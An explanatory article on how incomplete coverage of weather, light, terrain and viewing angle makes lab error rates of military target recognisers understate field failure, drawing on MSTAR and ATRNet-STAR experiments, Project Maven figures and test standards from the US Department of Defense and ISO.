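# Environmental coverage in the testing of autonomous perception and targeting systems

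## What a test error rate measures

Autonomous perception systems turn readings from cameras, radar and other sensors into reports of what is nearby, such as a pedestrian, a truck or a missile launcher. Targeting systems use these reports to select objects to attack or propose them to a person. Developers and buyers usually use lab tests to estimate how often the reports are wrong. Here, "lab tests" means evaluation on stored data, in simulation or on a controlled range. Environmental coverage is the share of the intended working conditions, such as weather, light, terrain and clutter, that a test includes. A system that scores well on a test with low coverage can still fail often in the field.

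Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described such a case in December 2021. An experimental target recogniser had learned from one sensor's images of a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from another sensor, which was used to look for several missiles from a near-vertical angle. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* quotes Simpson as saying the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", and reports that its confidence was about 90%. He blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

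This result comes from an official's remark, not a published test. Simpson was well placed to know it, since his duties, as listed in the U.S. Air Force's *Daniel L. Simpson* biography, included evaluation and oversight of Air Force intelligence and reconnaissance. But Defense One doesn't report how many images were used, how the answers were scored, or what the program scored in the earlier runs in which it performed well. The 90% may be the typical score that the program attached to its answers, or the share of answers to which it attached a high score. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* calls it a "confidence interval", but that term means a range around a statistical estimate. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles also changed together, so the poor result can't be attributed to the angle alone.

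Missy Cummings, a former Navy aviator who studies autonomous systems, calls algorithms "brittle" when they cannot adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. She told Defense One that algorithms become brittle when their training data include too much from one vantage point and too little from others. Makers of driverless cars can photograph more pedestrians, but an air force has far fewer chances to photograph another country's missiles from every side.

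### From sensor to decision

Recognition takes several steps, and "right 25% of the time" doesn't specify which of them the program got right. A sensor converts light, heat or radio echoes into a signal, and processing turns the signal into an image. Detection finds the regions that may hold an object. Classification names the object. Tracking links detections of the same moving object across successive images, and a decision stage, which may be software or a person, chooses what to do. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) also distinguishes detection from classification for synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds a detailed image of the ground from echoes collected by a moving antenna.

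The surroundings first affect the sensor. According to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), a sensor's ability to separate a signal from clutter depends on its design and stability, the processing, the origin of the signal, losses along the path and background noise. Fog adds losses along the path, and sun-warmed ground raises the background for a thermal camera until a warm engine no longer stands out. Surroundings also affect classification, since a vehicle looks different from another angle or when half hidden by a hedge. The SAR review adds two radar-specific effects, speckle (a grain across the whole image) and layover, in which the tops of tall objects appear to lean towards the antenna. Once the system acts, wind or mud may limit what it can physically do.

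Errors at one stage carry over to the next. If detection finds 80 of 100 vehicles and classification names 90% of those correctly, the system gets 72 right, though a test of the classifier alone would give 90%. Many public benchmarks test only the classifier, because each image is a small cut-out with one vehicle already in it. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that testers overestimate a system's performance when they feed its components only ideal inputs, without the noise and delay of real hardware and environments.

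### Counting errors

Take an invented test over a stretch of ground that holds 200 military trucks.

| | Truck really there | No truck there, or something else |
|---|---|---|
| System reports a truck | 180 correct reports | 60 false alarms |
| System reports nothing | 20 misses | no natural count |

The miss rate is the share of real targets that the system fails to recognise, here 20 of 200, or 10%. Recall is the share it does recognise, 180 of 200, or 90%. Precision is the share of the system's reports that are correct, 180 of 240, or 75%. A false alarm is a report of a target where there is nothing or some other object, such as a bus reported as a military truck. The last cell has no number because nobody can count how many times a system correctly reported nothing over empty ground, so testers often state false alarms per image, per hour or per square kilometre.

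Simpson's 25% could be a recall, a precision or the accuracy of the classifier, and each would mean something different to a user. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled systems, defines accuracy as the percentage of correct predictions over a specific dataset. Precision is especially dependent on the dataset. Suppose the invented system, with its software unchanged, is moved to similar ground with 20 trucks instead of 200. It finds 18 of them and still raises 60 false alarms. Recall is still 90%, but precision has dropped from 75% to 23%, so about three in four reports to the person at the screen are wrong.

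Developers can also trade one error for the other by moving the threshold, the score above which the system makes a report. A lower threshold gives fewer misses and more false alarms. A miss rate therefore means little without the false alarm rate at the same threshold.

### Where the test data come from

Developers of a learned recogniser usually divide their labelled images into three parts. They use training data to set the model's internal parameters, and validation data to choose settings and compare versions during development. They calculate the final score on test data, which play no part in training. Under the Department of Defense manual, validation data come from the same population as the training data, and test data may too. But the manual also requires an independent set that developers never see.

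Many developers shuffle one collection of images and split it, perhaps 70% for training and 30% for testing. Both parts then share the sensor, the season and the fields where the vehicles stood, and often the individual vehicles. Such a test shows whether the model has merely memorised its training images, but not how well it would work in other places, because any quirk of the collection that helps in training helps just as much in the test.

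MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles from the late 1990s, is a long-studied example. In its standard test, networks are trained on images taken at a depression angle (the angle at which the radar looks down) of 17° and tested on new images taken at 15°. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) describes the imaging conditions of the two sets as similar, and lists harder variants that go to 30° and 45°. Modern networks score about 99% on the standard test. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128 by 128 image, which removed the vehicle and left a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained on these frames identified the correct vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Radar researchers had warned since 2004 that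 the clutter around the MSTAR vehicles reveals which vehicle is shown.

*ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced a collection of images of civilian vehicles in varied scenes, because earlier collections had sampled their targets in ideal environments. This made it possible to change the ground as well. Shaya trained networks to tell 40 vehicle types apart on the collection's two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested them on factory, urban and woodland scenes.

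| What the network saw | Accuracy on held-out images from the training scenes | Accuracy on new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Ground only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

A developer who held back images only from the first two scenes would have reported an error rate of about 3%, but the rate on new ground was 77%. Hiding the new ground raised accuracy by eight points, so the ground was causing some of the errors. It accounts for only part of the loss, because accuracy with the vehicle alone also fell by more than 60 points. However, the "vehicle only" images still showed some ground, since the visible square was 80 pixels a side and the typical vehicle about 45, so the ground's true share of the loss may be larger.

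Viewing angle had a similar effect in an experiment that was closer to Simpson's case and changed one variable at a time. Shaya held the training data at 230 images per vehicle type. Networks trained on a single angle scored 83 to 89% on held-out images at that angle. Across all combinations of training angles, accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° from the test angle, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help. Because the tasks differ, the similarity between the 26% and Simpson's 25% means little.

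Two models with the same score can also differ in how much they rely on the surroundings. SARATR-X, pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, and ConvNeXt, pretrained on ordinary photographs, both reached 99.1% on MSTAR. With the vehicle removed, SARATR-X scored 79.2% and ConvNeXt 73.3%, a difference that the standard test did not show.

Shaya's paper is a single-author preprint that relies mainly on one network design, and the exact percentages depend on how the networks were trained. The dataset's official baselines are also evidence for the size of the scene effect. They run from 12.9% to 33.6% under the same change of scene.

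### Wrong outputs and field failures

A field failure is a wrong or missing result in actual use that harms the task or people. Some wrong outputs don't cause a field failure because a later stage or frame corrects them. A tracker that waits for three detections in a row will drop most false alarms that last a single frame, and a detector that misses a truck in one frame may find it in the next. If a system misses 10% of trucks in each frame, and the misses are independent, it will miss the same truck in three consecutive frames only 0.1% of the time. But misses caused by the surroundings are seldom independent. A truck covered in snow stays covered from one frame to the next, so the rate of missing a truck in all three frames may stay close to 10%.

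People also catch errors, provided something about the report looks odd. Simpson's recogniser would have given an operator little sign of error, because its confidence stayed high when its answers were wrong. In one of Shaya's experiments, 30 vehicle types had training images at the test angle, and the other ten had none closer than 45° to it. The networks correctly identified only 9.0% of the images of those ten types and assigned 89.5% to one of the 30 familiar types. An operator would have had little reason to suspect these errors, because the system gave the name of a known vehicle and did fairly well on the other 30 types.

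Other field failures involve no faulty component. A classifier may name a vehicle correctly, but only after the vehicle has moved. The Department of Defense guidebook mentions an acoustic communications array that may interfere with a sonar on the same craft, and navigation software that may rest on wrong assumptions about how the platform can move. It also cites a hazard analysis of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already gone through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes, but the analysts found 50 further safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. One finding, which no set of test images would have exposed, was that the handover between person and software was in some cases ambiguous.

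### Describing the conditions of a test

Testers need to state the conditions under which they measured an error rate. A factor is a property of the surroundings, such as light or ground cover, and its levels are the values it can take, such as night or snow. In Shaya's scene experiment, the factor was the scene, and the test moved from two levels to three others. A condition class is a group of situations with similar conditions, such as night or snow cover, for which testers report a separate error rate.

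A system's operating envelope is the set of conditions in which its makers intend it to work; road-vehicle engineers call this the operational design domain. Its operational profile is how often each class of condition occurs in use. Two recognisers with identical software may both have snow in their envelopes, but one may operate in snow for five days a year and the other for five months. Their failure rates in use can differ widely, because the overall rate is an average of the failure rates for each class of condition, weighted by how often that class occurs.

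Developmental tests check whether a system meets its specification. Operational tests check whether typical users can do the real task with it under realistic conditions. US law, as published by govinfo, defines the operational test of a weapon as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine its fitness for typical military users. A recogniser can pass every developmental test and then fail an operational test in snow because its specification did not include snow. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI* (Cummings, 2026) argues from the record of driverless cars that real-world testing is essential for weapons too, and that relying on simulation alone could lead to catastrophic oversights.

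## How omitted conditions lower the measured failure rate

A recogniser's overall failure rate is the average of its failure rates in each class of conditions, weighted by how often each class occurs. The same software can therefore have different overall rates in a test set and in the field if the mix of conditions differs.

Sort every target into exactly one condition class. Let eᵢ be the miss rate in class i, fᵢ the share of field targets that appear in that class, and tᵢ the share of lab-test targets that do. Of N targets in the field, fᵢN belong to class i, and the system misses eᵢfᵢN of them. Adding up the misses over all classes and dividing by N gives the field rate. The same count with the test's shares gives the lab rate. With Σ for the sum over all classes:

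field rate = Σ fᵢeᵢ

lab rate = Σ tᵢeᵢ

field rate − lab rate = Σ (fᵢ − tᵢ)eᵢ

Both sets of shares add up to 100%, so the differences between them add up to zero. If the system had the same miss rate in every class, these differences would cancel out and there would be no gap. A gap appears only when the shares differ and the miss rate varies between classes.

If a test omits some classes of conditions and keeps the others in their field proportions, the gap between the field and measured miss rates is the field share of the omitted classes multiplied by the difference between their average miss rate and that of the tested classes. Omission lowers the measured failure rate when the omitted conditions are harder on average than the tested ones, and raises it when they are easier. The first case is common because test data are easier to collect in good conditions. The ATRNet-STAR paper makes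 this complaint about earlier radar collections.

### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, a vehicle recogniser looks for military trucks from a drone. Each truck is counted under only one condition, so a truck on a snowy night counts under snow, not night.

| Condition class | Miss rate | Share of field trucks | Share of lab trucks | Points added to field rate | Points added to lab rate |
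|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 2% | 50% | 90% | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Haze or rain | 10% | 25% | 10% | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Night | 30% | 15% | 0% | 4.5 | 0 |
| Snow | 60% | 10% | 0% | 6.0 | 0 |
| All | | 100% | 100% | 14.0% | 2.8% |

Both counts are correct, but the developer reports a miss rate of 2.8% and users experience 14.0%, five times as much. If the developer had tested on clear and hazy days in their field ratio of two to one, the lab rate would have been 4.7%, so the excess of clear days accounts for 1.9 points of the 11.2-point gap. The other 9.3 points come from omitting night and snow, which contain a quarter of the trucks in the field but three quarters of the misses.

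The lab rate is also a poor guide to what developers should improve. Halving the clear-day miss rate to 1% would cut the lab rate from 2.8% to 1.9%, but the field rate only from 14.0% to 13.5%. Halving the miss rate in snow would lower the field rate by three percentage points and leave the lab rate unchanged.

The shares in the table are shares of trucks, not of days. If it snows on 20% of days but trucks move half as often in snow, the share of trucks in snow is about 11%. Other measures need different weights, such as shares of operating hours for false alarms per hour. Precision has to be recomputed from the total counts of correct reports and false alarms, because an average weighted by trucks gives the wrong answer.

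The formula also assumes that a class is equally hard in the lab and in the field. Haze on a test range may be thinner than haze where the system is used. When the rates within a class differ, the gap has a second part, equal to the sum over classes of the field share times the difference between the field and lab miss rates. If real haze caused 14% misses instead of the 10% measured on the range, this would add 0.25 × 4 = 1 percentage point, and the field rate would be 15%. The developer has no measured rates for night and snow, so it can only set bounds on what those conditions might add.

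### Repeated looks at the same truck

Repeated misses are more likely when the surroundings stay the same from one look to the next, and the size of the increase can be calculated from the class miss rates. With a miss rate of 14% and independent looks, three looks in a row would all miss 0.14³ of the time, or 0.27%.

But if the condition persists and the looks are independent only within each class, the correct calculation cubes each class's miss rate first and then takes the average:

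0.50 × 0.02³ + 0.25 × 0.10³ + 0.15 × 0.30³ + 0.10 × 0.60³ = 0.026, or 2.6%

The 2.6% figure is more than nine times the first answer, and snow accounts for 2.2 of the 2.6 percentage points. A designer who starts from the lab rate of 2.8% makes a far larger error. Cubing that rate gives one truck missed on all three looks in about 46,000, whereas the field figure is one in 39.

Even 2.6% may be too low, because the calculation assumes that each look at a truck in snow has an independent 40% chance of success. If the same trucks stay hidden in every look, the three-look failure rate rises towards the single-look rate of 14%.

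Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, derived the same result for software. They were studying a technique for critical uses such as flight control, in which several teams write programs to one specification and the system takes a majority vote. For each possible input, they considered the proportion of all such programs that would fail on it. The average of this proportion, weighted by how often each input occurs in use, is the failure rate of a typical program. The chance that two programs fail together is the average of its square, which gives:

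chance that both fail = (average failure rate)² + variance of the failure rate across inputs

Programs fail independently only if every input is equally hard, because only then is the variance zero. Eckhardt and Lee illustrated this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one of two equally likely conditions and 60% under the other. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent. For two looks by the vehicle recogniser, the square of the average failure rate is 1.96% and the variance adds 3.26 points, so both looks fail 5.22% of the time. After one miss, the chance that the next look also fails is therefore 37%, compared with the average of 14%.

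Small differences in difficulty between inputs can matter a lot when the required failure rate is very low. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000. If the programs failed independently, a vote among five of them would fail less than once in a billion inputs. Under the spread of difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee assumed, reaching that rate takes seventeen programs. They chose the spread themselves because nobody had yet measured one.

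They also showed that adding programs can increase the failure rate. On an input where more than half of all programs fail, a majority vote fails more often than a single program. The vehicle recogniser has this problem in snow. Designers use voting rules to suppress false alarms, but if the recogniser reports a truck only when at least two of three looks detect it, its miss rate in snow rises from 60% to 65%. Over all conditions, the two-of-three rule misses 10.5% of trucks, compared with 5.3% if the looks were independent. A majority of fifteen looks misses 8.6%. With many more looks, the rate rises towards 10%, the share of trucks in snow, because the majority then nearly always fails in snow and nearly always succeeds in other conditions.

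Later experiments support the claim that separate programs share failures. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) calls the correlation "a robust result", found in work sponsored by NASA, the nuclear industry and others. One explanation it offers is that independent developers make similar mistakes on the inherently difficult parts of a problem. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) examined 48 programs written by AI coding agents. Most never failed, but two or more programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

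Neural networks that classify images also share errors, even when they are trained separately. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, varied the training data, the network design and the starting weights. Even the most diverse networks had errors with a correlation close to 0.60, where 0 means no linear association and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same images. If two vehicle recognisers each missed 14% of trucks and their errors had that correlation, both would miss 9.2% of trucks, compared with 2.0% if their errors were independent. The experiments used small standard images, such as handwritten characters, and did not vary the weather, so the figure of 0.60 may not carry over to trucks.

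Using different sensors helped more. Gottschalk and colleagues simulated this by giving each network a different flat projection of a three-dimensional digit. This lowered the correlation, but the combined system still performed worse than one made of independent networks would. The result fits *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, which extends Eckhardt and Lee's model and predicts that programs built by different methods fail together less often. A second daylight camera on the drone struggles on the same nights as the first, whereas a thermal camera struggles in other conditions, such as over sun-warmed ground.

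Testing can make failures more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each program more reliable but may make the programs less diverse. Suppose the developer of the vehicle recogniser removes every miss on clear and hazy days and changes nothing else. The field miss rate falls from 14% to 10.5%, but the chance that a second look fails after a first miss rises from 37% to 47%, because all the remaining misses happen at night or in snow. Latent software faults also cluster when one condition triggers them.

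### How large the gap is in practice

The vehicle recogniser's 60% miss rate in snow is an assumption, and measured effects vary widely. *A Search and Detection Autonomous Drone System* (2022) tested a drone that looks for people in snow, with and without falling flakes superimposed on the images. The flakes raised the error rate of ResNet, a deep image-recognition network, from 5.7% to 10.3%, and that of a second network from 26.9% to 41.8%. Neither rate doubled, but the test added only flakes, and a real snowfall may also dim the light and cover the person.

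Terrain had a much larger effect in Shaya's 2026 experiment, where the error rate rose from about 3% on familiar ground to 77% on new ground. Even a rare condition can cause most of the errors in the field if the system does badly enough in it. By the formula above, a user who met new ground only 10% of the time would see an error rate of about 11%, more than three times the rate on held-out images from the training scenes.

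These two results support the direction of the claim, but a tester can't assume a standard penalty for bad conditions. Two networks given the same snowflakes had different penalties, and the loss on new ground was many times larger than either.

### The Maven figures

Project Maven, a US military programme, began in 2017 with software to find objects in drone video and later expanded to satellite images. Image analysts had a poor opinion of the tools that preceded it. According to SCSP's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), earlier automated tools were sensitive to weather, lighting and terrain, which reinforced the belief that only people could interpret complex scenes reliably.

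The most widely repeated accuracy figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Air Force Times reports that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time overall, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell below 30% in adverse conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. Newswav's *'We want to use it for everything'* gives the under-30% figure for desert terrain such as western Iraq, where weather can abruptly change the landscape, and lists snow, dense foliage and decoys as further obstacles. The two accounts differ on which condition caused the drop. Neither establishes how many images the testers used, or whether misidentifying an object counted the same as missing it.

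The overall figure also means little unless we know what share of the test objects were in each condition. Suppose the 60% covers both good and bad conditions, and accuracy in bad conditions is 30%. Accuracy in good conditions must then have been 70% if a quarter of the test objects were in bad conditions, or 90% if half were. The same overall figure could therefore describe two very different systems. In a new place, the first would score 50% if half the objects were in bad conditions, and the second would score 75% if only a quarter were.

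The comparison with people has a similar gap. Air Force Times gives no human score for bad conditions, so the analysts' 84% can't be compared with the 30%, and comparing it with the 60% is fair only if the analysts saw the same images. People probably lose accuracy in bad conditions too. *Seeing eye-to-eye?* (2020) tested people and three neural networks on images with altered shapes and colours, and both groups did worse than on normal images. The networks scored 76 to 81% on normal images and had median scores of 46 to 52% on altered ones, where the human median was 74%. None of the alterations imitated weather, but the result makes it risky to assume that analysts would still score 84% in a snowstorm.

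*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven, reports that more than half of Maven's early detections were incorrect. This measures precision, so it doesn't conflict with a system that identifies 60% of objects. Another review of the book, *Point, click, destroy*, reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. These figures are second-hand and have no sample size, but Shaya's results make a drop of that size plausible.

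All of these figures are old, and there are few newer ones. Kraus notes that the programme has a classified budget and has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years. Manson (2026), in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, reports that every branch of the US military now uses the Maven platform. An official told her that computer vision had raised the number of targets the US could hit from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding language models had raised it to 5,000. She still describes AI as a narrow and faulty tool, but neither she nor Kraus gives a newer accuracy rate for bad weather.

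CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says that human analysts remain responsible for checking the labels. Such checks are better at catching false alarms than misses. An analyst can reject a box drawn around a bus, but is less likely to notice a truck that the software never marked, because the software is meant to direct the analyst's attention to the objects it flags.

Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led Maven, argued for accepting weak early performance. According to Manson, he pushed the military to use minimally tested systems in live wars because he thought it was the only way to improve them and build users' trust. Field use supplies the conditions that a lab test lacks, but it exposes the first users and the people around them to the failures that reveal which conditions are hard. They can't judge that risk beforehand from a test that left those conditions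 out.

### When a test overstates failure

The bias reverses when hard conditions make up a larger share of the test than of actual use. If a tester divides the test trucks equally among the vehicle recogniser's four classes, the lab failure rate becomes 25.5%, almost twice the field rate of 14.0%. A test suite assembled from past failures also overstates the failure rate, often by more.

Such a suite is still useful because it measures the miss rate in each class. If the trucks in each class are typical of that class, the tester can multiply those rates by the field shares and recover 14.0%. Trucks that an earlier version missed usually aren't typical. If the snow images show only such trucks, the tester can use them to count how many old failures the new version has fixed, but not to estimate how often it will miss a truck in snow.

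Operators may also avoid the conditions in which a system does badly. If they stop using the vehicle recogniser in snow, its field failure rate falls to 8.9%. If they also stop using it at night, the rate falls to 4.7%, which is still above the 2.8% reported from the lab. The lab test would overstate the field failure rate only if operators avoided most hazy and rainy days as well. If they used the system only on clear days, the rate would be 2.0%.

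With avoidance, the 8.9% rate also covers only the trucks that the system looked for. A commander who needs to know about every truck, and has no other way to find the ones in snow, would miss all of those and 18% of trucks overall. This is worse than the 14% missed with the system left on, even though the operators would see fewer errors.

Dong, Cappuccio and colleagues, in *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet*, describe robotaxis in San Francisco that faced speed limits and stayed within particular urban areas, without access to highways. A failure rate measured under those restrictions applies to those streets and speeds. It could be higher or lower elsewhere, depending on how hard the excluded roads are for the vehicle.

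In war, the opponent helps determine how often each condition occurs in the field. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times in an article carried by Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. He considers it effective in massive offensives, where targets are not camouflaged. An army that learned of the vehicle recogniser's weakness could choose to move in bad weather. If 40% of the trucks moved in snow, and the shares for other conditions shrank in proportion, the field miss rate would rise from 14% to 29% with no change in the software.

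## Listing the conditions the system will meet

The formula for the field miss rate covers only the conditions someone has listed. If a condition isn't on the list, nobody measures its miss rate or its share of the field trucks, so the sum leaves it out. Testers therefore need the list before they collect images, along with some idea of what it omits.

### From the task to the list

The tester starts with a plain statement of what the system is for and where people will use it. For the vehicle recogniser, it could be "find military trucks from a drone, over farmland and small towns, in any month". Here "trucks" implies loads and canvas covers, "from a drone" implies the viewing angle, and "in any month" implies snow. The tester lists these as factors and gives each one a few levels.

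| Part of the situation | Factor | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Load | empty, loaded, under canvas |
| Target | Concealment | in the open, half hidden by trees, under a net |
| Target | Motion | parked, moving |
| Sensor | Viewing angle | shallow, middle, steep |
| Surroundings | Light | day, dusk, night |
| Surroundings | Weather | clear, haze, rain, falling snow |
| Surroundings | Ground | grass, bare soil, town, snow cover |

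These seven factors give 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 2,592 combinations, but some can't occur. A truck under a net strung between poles can't be moving, which removes 432 combinations and leaves 2,160. Testers should remove a combination only if it is physically impossible. Rare combinations stay on the list. Combinations that the operating rules forbid also stay, because operators sometimes break the rules or the weather changes unexpectedly.

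Levels need measurable boundaries, such as millimetres of rain per hour instead of "heavy rain". The boundaries should also separate conditions in which the system performs differently, and equal steps on a scale don't guarantee that. The networks that Shaya trained on radar images taken at 45° identified 71.9% of vehicles at 30° but only 41.6% at 60°, although both angles were 15° from the training angle. A single level from 30° to 60° would have hidden the difference. Testers can't know in advance where performance will change, so it is safer to start with narrow levels and merge those with similar miss rates.

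The tester then sorts the combinations into condition classes. For the vehicle recogniser, trucks in falling or lying snow go in the snow class. Of the remaining trucks, those at dusk or in the dark count as night, those in daytime haze or rain form their own class, and the rest count as clear day. The tester keeps a record of the detailed combinations, because the recogniser may perform much worse on trucks under nets than on other trucks in the same class. The tester separately measures how many of the 2,160 combinations a test set contains.

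### Three existing lists

Testers can borrow factors from published lists. The Department of Defense guidebook groups its factors under weather, terrain, background clutter, threats and friendly forces. Some are easy to forget, such as the angle of the sun, how surfaces absorb and lose heat, wildlife, and radio traffic from others. The guidebook estimates that there are billions to trillions of possible combinations. That is plausible, since thirty factors with two levels each give about a billion combinations, and forty give about a trillion. But the list contains no levels, so testers still have to decide, for example, what counts as poor visibility.

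For road vehicles, the International Organization for Standardization's ISO 34503 sets out a hierarchy of operating conditions and a format for describing them. ISO (2023) divides the conditions into fixed scenery, environmental conditions, and dynamic elements such as other road users. Environmental conditions include weather, particles in the air, light and the vehicle's data connection. The standard also distinguishes the operational design domain from the "target operational domain", the real conditions in the place where the vehicle will run. Suppose the developer designs the vehicle recogniser for temperatures down to −10 °C, and the army sends it to a region where winter nights reach −25 °C. The list has to include those nights even though they fall outside the design domain. ISO also considers testing outside the design domain important for ensuring that people don't misuse the vehicle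 in situations it wasn't designed for.

The MSTAR radar programme listed its conditions in the 1990s, calling situations close to the reference data "standard operating conditions" and larger departures "extended operating conditions". *MSTAR extended operating conditions* (Keydel, Lee and Moore, 1996) described the extended set as designed to reflect real battlefields. The set covered views from every side, a range of depression angles, and the squint angle, which is how far the radar looks ahead of or behind the line at right angles to its flight path. It also covered turrets and other moving parts, fitted equipment, differences between vehicles of one type, and objects that hide the target or overlap it in the image.

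| | Department of Defense guidebook | ISO 34503 | Keydel and colleagues on MSTAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather and light | ten factors | temperature, wind, rain, snow, particles, light | none |
| Ground and fixed objects | vegetation, structures, surface, snow and ice | road type, shape and surface, junctions | objects that hide or overlap the target |
| Variation in the target | none | types of road user | pose, moving parts, equipment, individual differences |
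| Sensor position | distance | no heading | depression, aspect and squint angles |
| Opponent's actions | yes | no heading | none |

The lists differ partly because they were written for different sensors. Radar works in the dark and through cloud, so MSTAR's planners had less reason to list light and weather than the makers of a camera system would. *Operating condition modeling for ATR fusion assessment* (Kahler, Blasch and Goodwon, 2007) makes the point that the conditions that matter depend on the sensor's wavelength and vary widely between optical, infrared and radar sensors. A tester who adds a thermal camera to the drone therefore has to go through the list again. For the vehicle recogniser, the best starting list would take weather and terrain from the guidebook and target variation from MSTAR, with boundaries as objective as those ISO asks for.

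### The drop between standard and extended conditions

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition*, measured how much accuracy several networks lose on MSTAR when one condition changes. The networks include A-ConvNet, an established network for radar images, and HDANet, the team's own design, which is meant to separate the vehicle from the ground before identifying it.

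| What changes between training and test | Vehicle types | A-ConvNet | HDANet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing (standard conditions) | 10 | 98.1% | 99.6% |
| Fitted equipment | 4 | 96.7% | 98.5% |
| Version of the vehicle | 4 | 96.3% | 98.4% |
| Depression angle, from 17° to 30° | 4 | 89.5% | 96.3% |
| Part of the image blanked out | 10 | 74.8% | 86.5% |
| Scene | 3 | 69.1% | 94.8% |

A-ConvNet's error rate rises from 1.9% under standard conditions to 30.9% in a new scene. The scenes were all flat grassland in different parts of the United States, and differed in such things as the height and wetness of the grass. Few people listing test conditions would count two grass fields as separate conditions. The 1996 description of the extended conditions doesn't mention a change of scene, and Li and colleagues say they were the first to examine it on MSTAR.

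The rows aren't strictly comparable. The scene test has only three vehicle types, so guessing would score about 33%, compared with 10% for ten types. It also has its own, smaller training set, taken at steeper angles, which may account for part of the loss. The blanked-out squares simulate trees and buildings, and the table gives the result for the most severe setting. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020) notes that researchers in this field have created so many versions of the standard and extended conditions that their methods can't be compared directly. A report that a recogniser "passed extended conditions" therefore means little unless it gives the exact levels.

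HDANet lost only about five points in the new scene, but this doesn't make it safe on new ground in general. *ATRNet-STAR* also reports tests of HDANet on a newer collection, where networks of its kind scored poorly after a change of scene. Moving from open ground to factories, streets and woods is a much larger change than moving between grasslands.

Even that collection, which covers five scenes, four depression angles and two radar bands, has gaps. Most of its images were taken between 8 pm and 2 am, in light wind and without rain or snow. Its extended tests change one imaging condition at a time, so a recogniser could do well on each of them and still fail when several conditions change together, as with a wet vehicle seen from a steep angle in a wood.

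### Hazards without a fault

A recogniser may miss a truck in a new field without any broken part or programming error. The car industry has a separate standard for such cases, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality". According to the British Standards Institution, ISO 21448 deals with hazardous behaviour caused by performance limitations, while the ISO 26262 series covers system failures. *Automotive Industry Insights*, from ASAM, an association that sets standards for vehicle testing, describes much of the work as a search for triggering conditions, the specific circumstances in which a limitation appears.

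ISO (2022) sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether people know about them and whether they are hazardous. The vehicle recogniser might have these examples:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | a truck on open grass on a clear day | a truck covered in snow |
| Unknown | a new paint colour that the system happens to handle well | a new paint colour that makes the system miss the truck |

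Engineers can remedy known hazards by improving the function, tightening the specification or restricting the use, according to the software company itemis. They look for unknown hazards by analysing scenarios, running simulations and trying the system in real operation. Once they discover a hazardous scenario, it counts as known, but the system still fails in it until somebody applies a remedy. The paint example also shows why a tester can't fill in the lower row beforehand, since the two colours look equally harmless until the test.

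Hazard analysis finds some of these conditions by starting from the harm and working backwards. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends one such method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, for problems of test coverage. Analysts take each output that controls what happens next and ask how it could cause harm by its presence, its absence, its timing or its duration. They then look for circumstances that could produce each case. Applied to the vehicle recogniser's reports, the questions add factors that no weather list contains:

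| Hazard | Factors to add |
|---|---|
| The system reports a military truck, but it is something else | buses, fire engines, former army trucks in civilian use |
| The system reports nothing, but a truck is there | mud on the lens, a camera that has been hot for hours |
| The report arrives too late | speed of the truck, delay on the radio link |
| The report stays on the map after the truck has left | time since the last look, another vehicle in the same place |

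A more traditional analysis covers the ways each component might fail. It would include a camera failure, but itemis warns that this approach misses hazards without a clear fault.

People's behaviour belongs in the analysis too. *What is SOTIF*, by the simulation company Ansys, gives the example of a distracted driver who doesn't notice a collision warning. A drone crew might fly higher than planned to avoid gunfire, which makes every truck smaller in the image. The analysis should also include changes over time. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written by the National Academies for the US Air Force, mentions dirt on sensors, slow changes in the landscape and updates to a sensor's software. Any of these can alter the data a recogniser receives even when the weather stays the same.

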